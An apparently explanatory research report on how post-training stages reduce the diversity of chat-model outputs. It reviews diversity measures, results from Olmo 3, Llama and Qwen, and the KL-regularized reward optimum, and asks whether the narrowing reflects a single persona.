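# Loss of output diversity after RLHF as evidence for a single persona

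## How a chat model is made and how the variety of its answers is measured

Developers build chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, from base models, which have learned only to predict text. A model's answers become less varied during post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chat model given the same story title many times tends to write stories with similar characters, events and style. This report calls the loss of variety narrowing. Mode collapse is severe narrowing, in which one or a few answers have most of the probability.

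Discussions of why chat models lose variety in their answers usually name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chat model to give answers that a second model, trained on human ratings, scores highly. Other training stages can also reduce variety. Some researchers take the loss as a sign that post-training leaves a chat model with a single persona, a character with stable traits, values and style. Whether they are right depends on what the training rewards and what the measures of variety can detect.

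### Next-token prediction and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on a large body of text adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a sentence continues with "tea" in seven documents out of ten and with "coffee" in three, the best prediction is 70% "tea" and 30% "coffee". A model that put all its probability on "tea" would incur a huge loss on the other three documents. The pseudonymous writer janus concluded in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) that this kind of training favours as much entropy, or spread, as fits the data.

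To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. With temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 gives 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and 2 gives 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3%. The tokens' ranking stays the same at every temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%.

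### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. People write some of these demonstrations, and other models write many of them. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied one set of chat models whose demonstrations all came from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Because SFT rewards giving high probability to the demonstrated answers, a narrow set of demonstrations can produce a model with a narrow range of answers, even without human ratings.

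RLHF adds two steps. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer the raters preferred. The reward model turns each prompt and answer into one number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. RLHF rewards a high predicted rating. Kirk and colleagues used the standard form of the reward:

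R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and RM is the reward model's score. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of the SFT model, and β sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this shift. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05.

The penalty matters for variety. Without it, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, a model can get the best possible score by putting all its probability on one highest-scoring answer. This is true even if several answers tie, because the score is the same however the model divides its probability among them. With the penalty, the best distribution is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(R/β), where R is now the reward model's score alone. Two answers with equal scores therefore keep their original proportions, but small gaps in score still have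 large effects. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, a β of 0.05 multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4, and the even split becomes 88% to 12%. A standard reward model also scores each answer by itself, so the training signal doesn't reflect how often the model has already given that answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, measuring both against a reference copy of the model. The training loss falls as the margin between the two widens.

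A more recent stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final number in a maths problem is right, whether code passes its tests, or whether a text keeps to a required format. Any answer that passes the check is rewarded, however the model reached it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes a common order of stages, SFT followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning, in Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published weights and training data. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage did not use the KL penalty that, in RLHF, limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

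Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for the lost variety. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, calls the setting useless after preference training. That is too strong mathematically, since a temperature of 2 turns a 90–10 split between two tokens into 75–25, but it is closer to the truth in practice. When Lanchantin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, invent 10,000 random people, it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. Changing the temperature did not help, because quality fell sharply. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, likewise found that answers to open-ended prompts stayed similar in meaning at high temperatures.

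This is probably because temperature acts on individual tokens, while the narrowing is in whole answers. Raising it makes every unlikely token more probable, both those that would lead to a different good answer and those that break the grammar or the format. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for this. It estimates how often at least one of several attempts at a problem could succeed if the sampler had direct access to the model's probabilities over final answers. Temperature and other token-level methods fell well short of that estimate.

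### Measures of variety

Variety can be measured among answers to the same prompt or among answers to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues did both, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For variety per prompt, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the 500 scores. For variety across prompts, they pooled the first answer to every prompt and computed one score for the pool. A model has no variety per prompt but plenty across prompts if it gives one fixed answer to each prompt and those answers differ from one another. If both kinds of variety are low, the model's answers resemble one another whatever the prompt, which is closer to what one would expect of a persona with a settled style.

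Sampling settings also affect the scores. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens at each step. This removes some variety before it is measured, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. Sixteen answers is also a small sample, so an answer with a probability of 2% will be missing from about 72% of such sets.

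The simplest measure is answer entropy. A researcher sorts the answers into kinds, takes the share p of each kind and computes −Σ p log₂ p, which gives the entropy in bits. Ten answers that split 5/3/2 have an entropy of 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.49 bits. Ten that split 9/1 have 0.14 + 0.33, or about 0.47 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, 2.8 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Answer entropy works well for numbers, names and multiple-choice questions. For essays, it depends on which answers the researcher counts as the same.

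Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid that decision by using degrees of similarity. They borrow from ecology, where the effective number of species in a population is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. The calculation starts with a table K that holds the similarity of every pair among n answers, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The eigenvalues λ of K/n are never negative and always sum to one, so they can stand in for the shares:

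Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, the number of answers, when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of diversity measures, places it in a family of measures, most of which can also be read as an effective number of distinct items. If all similarities are either 0 or 1, the Vendi score equals the effective number calculated from answer entropy.

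Mean distance between sentence embeddings is the most common measure of semantic diversity, the degree to which repeated answers differ in meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It often goes by the name SBERT, after the Sentence-BERT embedding models. Friedman and Dieng object that an average of this kind grows less sensitive as variety rises. The arithmetic for ten answers bears them out, on the simplifying assumption that answers of one kind are identical and answers of different kinds have nothing in common:

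| How ten answers divide | Entropy (bits) | Vendi score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/1 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| 5/3/2 | 1.49 | 2.8 | 0.69 |
| 2/2/2/2/2 | 2.32 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| all different | 3.32 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

Going from five kinds of answer to ten doubles the Vendi score but raises the mean distance only from 0.89 to 1.00. Both measures are only as reliable as the similarities used to compute them. Karouzos and colleagues computed both from the same embeddings, and they caution that agreement between the two is expected and is not independent confirmation.

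Wording needs a measure of its own. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the older way to score lexical diversity was to count the different n-grams in a set of answers. Longer answers distort that count, so researchers now prefer expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). EAD divides the number of different n-grams, U, by the number that random draws from a vocabulary of size V would give in a text with C n-grams:

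EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C))

Researchers average the result over n from 1 to 5. EAD does not measure meaning, so it can rise with a richer vocabulary even as the texts become more alike. In story writing, Karouzos and colleagues saw it rise from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in a chat model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Embeddings can also miss disagreement, since two answers that take opposite sides of a dispute can lie close together. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier addresses this by estimating the probability that one text entails another and the probability that the two contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the contradiction probability from the entailment probability, average over all pairs and subtract the result from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers entail one another, a score near 1 that they are logically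 unrelated, and a score above 1 that contradictions outweigh entailments. Because the classifiers were trained on single sentences, researchers have to break longer answers up before scoring them. High scores are also hard to interpret, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions they found on disputed topics reflected several real stances or incoherence.

### Where token entropy goes wrong

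Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. It is easy to compute because the model outputs those probabilities at every step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert it into a Branching Factor, the effective number of plausible next steps. They found that the Branching Factor often falls as a text goes on, so a measurement taken at the start may not hold later in the text.

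A more serious problem is that token entropy may not reflect how much the answers vary. janus described a language model that researchers at OpenAI had trained too hard to maximize a score for positive sentiment, and its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. If such a story has 200 tokens, and four words are equally likely at 100 of them, each of those 100 positions contributes 2 bits. The total is 200 bits, or 2²⁰⁰ possible wordings, but the entropy of the ending is zero if they all end at the wedding. Token entropy can also be low when the endings vary. Suppose the first word of a 200-token story determines which of ten equally likely endings follows, and every later word is then fixed. Token entropy averages less than 0.02 bits per token, but the entropy of the ending is about 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten endings.

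The wedding case came up in an argument over *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post based on work at the company Conjecture. The post compared several OpenAI models on prompts that called for a random whole number and did not find consistently higher entropy in the base model. A commenter replied that token entropy might look normal even if every story a model wrote arrived at the same wedding, and suggested embeddings as a better measure. The post's author had already tried embeddings and given up on them because they placed similar completions far apart. The commenter's objection applies more to stories and poems than to the post's own test, because when the whole answer is a number that fits in one token, the entropy of the token and the entropy of the answer are the same. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony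 and colleagues treated the diversity of token predictions and the diversity of whole outputs as separate quantities, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

### The question

Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a chat model which of two tasks it would rather do, and it gives the same answer nine times in ten. The entropy of its answers is 0.47 bits, but this figure doesn't show why one answer is so common. The model may be a chooser, a system that picks options according to how it ranks their outcomes and does so consistently across situations. Post-training may instead have selected one of the many characters the base model can write, and the common answer is the one that fits that character. Or that answer may already have been the most likely one in the base model, and training only made the distribution more peaked. AI welfare researchers who ask models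 what they prefer need to know which explanation is correct before they can treat a repeated answer as a preference.

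## How much variety is lost between base and chat models

The finished Olmo 3 chat models keep a little over a third of the base model's semantic diversity, according to Karouzos and colleagues, who followed the family through every stage of its training. Olmo 3 is the model family with the most detailed measurements, but researchers using other measures have also found losses in Llama, Qwen and the earlier Olmo 2. The size of the loss depends heavily on the task and on whether the measure includes wrong answers, and a few comparisons show almost no loss.

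In 2023, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF reduces variety among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. Later researchers disagreed about which stage of post-training is responsible. O'Mahony and colleagues attributed the loss in creative tasks to reward-based training, while Dang, Baek and colleagues attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Peeperkorn and colleagues found that variety in story writing dropped most at the DPO stage. Karouzos and colleagues, who review this work, argue that none of it separated the effect of a training method from the effect of its data.

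### The Olmo 3 comparison

Karouzos and colleagues tested a base model and 12 models made from it, each with 7 billion parameters. Six of the 12 come from two lines, Think and Instruct, which were each tested after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The Think models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Their SFT data were about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from a broader mix of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. The other six models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

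Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, including news summaries, maths, programming, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model gave 16 answers per prompt. The researchers removed the chain of thought before scoring, so their results cover variety only in the final answers.

Averaged over the tasks, the mean distance between sentence embeddings fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Sixteen answers from the base model therefore contained the equivalent of three or four distinct answers, and sixteen from a chat model contained fewer than two. Six of the tasks show the range:

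| Task | Mean distance: base | Think | Instruct | Vendi score: base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.202 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.081 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 0.319 | 0.146 | 0.113 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
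| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The PRISM result is the most relevant to preferences because its prompts cover topics on which people disagree. On these prompts, both chat models lost 78% of the base model's distance. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that, in the Think line, data from two teacher models could not represent the range of views these questions call for. But they warn that a distance score doesn't show which views were lost. A model could drop a viewpoint while its answers stay varied, or keep the stances that matter even though its answers look alike.

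The Alpaca results depend heavily on the measure. In the Think model, the mean distance more than halved, but the Vendi score barely changed and the NLI score, which measures how far answers entail or contradict one another, rose from 0.68 to 0.85. Distance and Vendi score can diverge if the base model's answers fall into a few widely separated groups, while the chat model's answers differ slightly in many directions.

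GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, rated the final chat models' less varied stories better than the base model's in 97% of comparisons. It is a fallible judge of fiction, and Karouzos and colleagues treat its ratings as supplementary.

All of these scores come from one model family at one size, sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0, and at the recommended settings its average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32. The matched temperature therefore slightly understates how varied the base model is in normal use, but the difference is small next to the fall to 0.12. Karouzos and colleagues ran this check only on the base model, and the chat models might also have gained some variety at 1.0. Every score is an average over sets of answers to the same prompt, so the study has no result on variety across prompts like the one from Kirk and colleagues.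 Such a result would be more informative about whether one persona runs through a model's answers.

### What each training stage removes

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's mean distance, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
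| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of the Think line's loss came at SFT. The Instruct line's SFT figure is harder to interpret because that stage started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62%. Training on the broader data then raised variety, recovering 40% of the loss on the median task, so further training can reverse at least some of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, but acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model may have its own effects.

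DPO then removed much more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line, probably because the Instruct line had more left. DPO reduces variety by making the less favoured answers less likely. It can do little of this in a model that already gives nearly the same answer every time, because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to that answer. Both lines ended with about the same amount of variety, which led Karouzos and colleagues to propose that the data determine when and how sharply variety disappears, but not how much remains. Two lines are weak evidence for this, particularly since one was developed from the other, and the researchers call for experiments that change the data directly.

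Reinforcement learning had a small average effect in both lines. The one large exception was on GSM8K, where the Instruct model regained 21 points at DPO and then lost 37 when it trained on verifiable rewards. Training on such rewards may make a model settle on the method that already succeeds most often, even though the rewards don't favour one correct method over another.

The 93% of variety that RL-Zero kept is limited evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety, because most of these models changed so little. Their accuracy on GSM8K lay between 50% and 61%, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One RL-Zero model with longer training on code improved from 1.6% to 66.5% of programs correct at the first attempt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The mean distance among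 all its programs stayed near the base model's level (0.44 against 0.41), but among its correct programs it was only 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model. In this case, where reinforcement learning improved the base model most, the correct programs did become more alike, though this is a single model on a single task.

Yang and colleagues also compared training stages, using the Branching Factor, their estimate of how many next tokens are plausible at each step. In story writing, SFT lowered it by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO lowered it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In a separate set of published models from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, SFT lowered the Branching Factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF, each brought it down to 2.17,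 so about nine tenths of the drop came before preference training. A version of DPO that kept collecting new preferences on the model's latest answers reduced the Branching Factor less than ordinary DPO did.

Diversity is lower after RLHF, but in several of these models most of the loss comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate demonstrations. However, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025) reported in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that SFT changed diversity very little. Karouzos and colleagues contrast this result with their own and attribute it to the breadth of the SFT data.

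### Varied wording, similar meaning

The Olmo 3 chat models used more varied wording than their base model. Averaged over the 15 tasks, EAD, the measure of lexical diversity, rose from 0.43 in the base model to 0.58 in both final chat models. On PRISM, it rose from 0.24 to 0.74 in Think and 0.70 in Instruct, while the distance in meaning fell by more than three quarters. Someone who reads several of a chat model's answers to a disputed question will probably find different wording but much the same content.

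This pattern appears mainly in open-ended writing. On GSM8K, EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32 in Think, and it also fell in XSum summaries. Part of the rise elsewhere may also come from repetition in the base model's output, since base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures and repetitive text scores low on EAD.

Logical variety fell less than the embedding distances would suggest. On PRISM, the NLI score was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct; a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. The Think model's answers to contested questions were close together in the embedding space but still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. In stories, all the models stayed above 1. The NLI scores don't support the conclusion that the Think model always takes the same side, which the embedding scores alone could suggest.

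### Answers without the chain of thought

The Think line might give similar answers because the reasoning it writes before answering leads to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each answer, which forced the model to answer immediately. They report that this restored no variety and conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights, not in the format of its answers.

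Their scores support this on 12 of the 15 tasks. Across those 12, the final Think model's mean distance averages 0.118 both with and without the chain of thought. But accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

Summaries, by contrast, became more varied without the chain of thought, but they also got worse. The mean distance among summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On the CNN/Daily Mail news articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model, and on XSum from 0.092 to 0.167. The judge preferred the model's CNN/Daily Mail summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with the chain of thought and 50% without it. The extra variety may be mostly different ways to write a bad summary, but distance scores can't be used to check this. The conclusion about the weights is well supported for maths,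 code, stories and contested questions, and doubtful for summaries. The test also put the models in a situation their training had not prepared them for.

### Correct and high-quality answers

Wrong answers complicate every comparison of this kind. A base model makes many mistakes, and mistakes tend to differ from one another. If post-training simply removes them, the variety score falls even though the model's choice among good answers is as wide as before. Karouzos and colleagues therefore computed the mean distance twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones. The fall among correct answers, divided by the fall among all answers, gives a rough idea of how much of the narrowing is more than the removal of errors. For the final Instruct model the scores work out as follows:

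| Task | All answers: base | Instruct | Correct only: base | Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Basic Python (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
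| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares of 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths and less than 10% for HumanEval. They also give 38% for MBPP, which is hard to reconcile with their own scores. In both sets of figures, nearly all of the narrowing in IFEval, most of it in maths and hardly any of it in HumanEval remains after errors are removed.

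HumanEval is the clearest case of a chat model losing almost no useful variety. Another measure, which compares the structure of correct programs and ignores names and layout, gave 0.590 for the base model, 0.593 for Instruct and 0.531 for Think. On MBPP the same measure fell from 0.927 for the base model to 0.693 for Instruct and 0.590 for Think, so the result doesn't extend to programming in general. Even the HumanEval result may be unreliable. The measure needs at least two correct programs per problem, and the base model found a working program within 16 attempts for only 14% of the problems. Its average may therefore come from a small group of easy problems, where programs have less room to differ.

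Repeated sampling helps less when a model's outputs are less varied. On GSM8K, the base model gets 56% of problems right on the first attempt and 80% when the most common answer from 16 attempts counts. The Think model improves only from 93.0% to 93.4%, so its extra attempts add almost no new information.

Shypula and colleagues (2025) reached a result more favourable to chat models in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the study found more variety among the high-quality outputs of preference-tuned models. This is compatible with the Olmo 3 scores, because a model can produce more kinds of good answer even if its good answers differ less on average. Suppose that in 16 attempts a base model writes two good stories, quite unlike each other, and a chat model writes 15 good ones of four kinds. The base model's good stories differ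 more on average, but the chat model gives a reader more kinds of good story.

The first of these is usually the relevant one for research on preferences. When a researcher asks a model which of two tasks it would rather do, neither answer is an error, so quality control can't explain why the model keeps giving the same answer.

### The opening words of an answer

The Branching Factor shows where in an answer the probabilities narrow. Yang and colleagues define it as

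B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole answer, in natural units, and N is its length in tokens. If an answer had exactly three equally likely tokens at every step, B would be 3. They estimated B from 50 sampled answers per prompt in Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to news and stories.

Chat models had a Branching Factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of an answer the gap could be much larger, from about 12 in a base model to 1.2 in its chat version. Compounded over five tokens, a factor of 12 gives almost 250,000 equally plausible openings, while a factor of 1.2 gives about 2.5. Post-training had a larger effect on every task than the other influences Yang and colleagues compared it with, such as model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt.

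The Branching Factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, and post-training does not explain this. The researchers replaced the first part of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The Branching Factor jumped and then fell again, in base models as well as chat models. A language model apparently becomes more predictable as it conditions on more of its own text, whatever training it has had. Post-training lowers the initial Branching Factor and makes the early decline steeper.

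Much of the narrowing happens in the first few words, and those words may cause the rest. Yang and colleagues tested this with a method called nudging. A base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of each answer, but wherever its most likely next token had a low probability, a much smaller chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied a single word. Most of these insertions came near the beginning, and the base model's Branching Factor then fell, as it does in a chat model. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the base model already contains narrow, predictable ways of continuing, and that post-training mostly teaches a model to open with words such as "Sure" that lead into them.

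The experiment supports a modest version of that claim. A few words from a chat model can make the rest of a base model's output much more predictable, and the small model can't have supplied the large one's knowledge or its later sentences. But the small model chose words exactly where the base model was unsure, which directly removed some of the branching, so part of the fall may result from the experiment's design. The branching factor is also measured per token, so even at a factor of 1.2, a 100-token answer still has about 80 million plausible versions.

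In one comparison, on science and maths exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the Branching Factor was 1.31 for the base model Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its chat version. The low temperature had already removed most of the branching from both. Although the two models were almost equally predictable token by token, the base model was much less consistent in its answers. The accuracy of its single answers had a standard deviation of 27.8 across samples, against 16.4 for the chat version.

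### Random numbers, games and poems

Narrowing is easy to detect in tasks that call for unpredictable answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four chat models made from it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's own chat model, and the other three were trained with Tulu 3, an openly published post-training recipe, and taken after SFT alone, after DPO and after the full recipe.

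They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. Truly random answers would include each of the 11 numbers about 136 times. The chat models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's gave it more than half the time. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. By the χ² statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, the chat models were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base model. The model with SFT alone was the most even of the four.

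Raising the temperature did not fix this. West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter chat models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers these models generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much of the added entropy came from tokens that were not valid answers.

The result changes when a model gives ten numbers in one answer. All the models then came closer to an even spread, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tulu models had χ² values of 18 to 23, more even than the base model's 29. By this measure there was no narrowing, but the chat models' lists still differed from random draws. Ten random draws from 11 numbers most often include three repeats, as did the base model's lists, while the most common number of repeats in every chat model's lists was zero. People asked to make up random numbers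 also avoid repeats. The chat models therefore spread their numbers in a way that looks deliberate rather than random, which they could do only because the earlier numbers were in the same answer. When each number comes from a separate answer, a chat model has no record of the previous ones.

West and Potts used several chat models made from one known base and found a difference that the older post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* had not. Their sequence results also show that a change in the prompt can easily hide this difference.

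West and Potts had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against an opponent that could read their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even, while a predictable one would lose. At 70 billion parameters, the base model's wins minus losses came to −15% of rounds, the SFT model's to −21% and Meta's chat model's to −50%. In a hiding game, where random play would score +71, the base model scored +51 and Meta's chat model −38. The chat models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

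In the last test, people compared pairs of four-line poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model and two of the chat models, judging which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but the most pleasant on none. Preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). If the raters whose judgments train reward models have similar tastes, reward-based training will favour pleasant poems over original ones. Four topics with five poems per model are too few to establish much about poetry, but the result offers a plausible reason why training on preferences narrows style.

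### Larger models

The Olmo 3 model in this study has 7 billion parameters, and many chat models are far larger. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that larger models keep less variety, even though they have absorbed more of their training data. They compared base and chat versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled every story on eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels.

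As model size increased, base models told more varied stories and chat models told less varied ones, so the gap between them widened. Springer and colleagues credit the benchmark NoveltyBench with first reporting the trend in chat models. Asking the model to brainstorm ideas first, or to write several different stories in one context, increased variety but did not close the gap. Under most conditions, larger chat models still told less varied stories than smaller ones. The exception was Llama, whose variety stayed about constant with size when it wrote several stories in one context.

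It is unclear whether this holds beyond stories. In West and Potts's single-number test, the 70-billion-parameter models, including the base models, spread their answers less evenly than the 8-billion-parameter ones. So chat models became less varied with size in both studies, but larger base models are not always more varied.

Springer and colleagues explain the trend by how closely a model fits its post-training data. Models that gave higher probability to held-out examples of those data wrote less varied stories, and adding more training examples reduced variety further. Larger models fit the data more closely and so take on more of their narrowness. To make this precise, they split the probability of an answer y to a prompt x into two parts:

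P(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z) dz

Here z is the content of an answer, such as its topic or plot. R is the probability that the model chooses that content, and Q is the probability of a particular text given that content. Post-training is meant to improve Q, so that the model writes a clear and helpful answer about the chosen content. Ordinary SFT also pulls R towards the demonstrations, so if they cover only a few kinds of content, the model chooses from a narrower range.

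They tested this by protecting R. During pretraining, each document came with a short note on its topic, setting and characters, so the model learned to write such notes before the text. During SFT, errors in predicting the notes did not count towards the loss, so the model was not directly trained to change its content. To answer a prompt, it first sampled a note and then wrote text to fit it. Ordinary SFT reduced variety by up to six times as much as this method. In story writing, a version with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in variety to the base model, at a quality similar to that of ordinary post-training. The method has to begin in pretraining, so it can't restore variety to existing chat models. But it shows that a small model can learn to follow instructions well while keeping most of the base model's range of content.

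## The view that a chat model is a sharper sample from the base distribution

Ordinary features of training may be enough to explain why chat models give less varied answers. The usual training objective strongly favours high-scoring answers, the scores come from people who tend to like familiar text, and the demonstrations often come from a few sources. Each of these would reduce variety even in a model with no character or preferences of its own. On this view, a chat model samples from a sharper version of its base model's distribution, and the answers it keeps repeating were already likely.

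In the strict sense, sharpening preserves the order of answers by likelihood. Suppose a base model asked to name a pet says "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time. If training raises "dog" to 95%, it has sharpened the distribution. If training raises "cat" to 95% instead, the model is equally predictable, but the order has reversed. Many arguments for this view support only the looser claim that training reweights answers the base model could already give.

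### The optimum of reward training with a KL penalty

For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability and R(y) the reward. RLHF with a KL penalty then tries to maximize

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL penalty. Both are averages over q, so they combine into one:

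J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / (p(y) · exp(R(y)/β)) ]

The products p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*). The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when q and q* are the same, so q* alone maximizes the objective. Tomihari and Sato (2026) use the same rewriting in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*.

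Because p usually belongs to the SFT model, the formula describes what preference training does to a model that SFT has already changed.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat q* as a target and ask how varied it is. If the target is narrow, a perfectly trained model will be narrow too, however good the data and however long the training. To compare two answers a and b, they divide one probability by the other, which removes Z:

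q*(a) / q*(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] · exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

The table applies this to the model that starts with 70% "dog" and 30% "cat". Each entry is the share of "dog" at the optimum.

| β | Equal rewards | "Dog" scores 0.1 higher | "Cat" scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 72.1% | 67.9% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| 0.01 | 70% | 99.998% | 0.01% |

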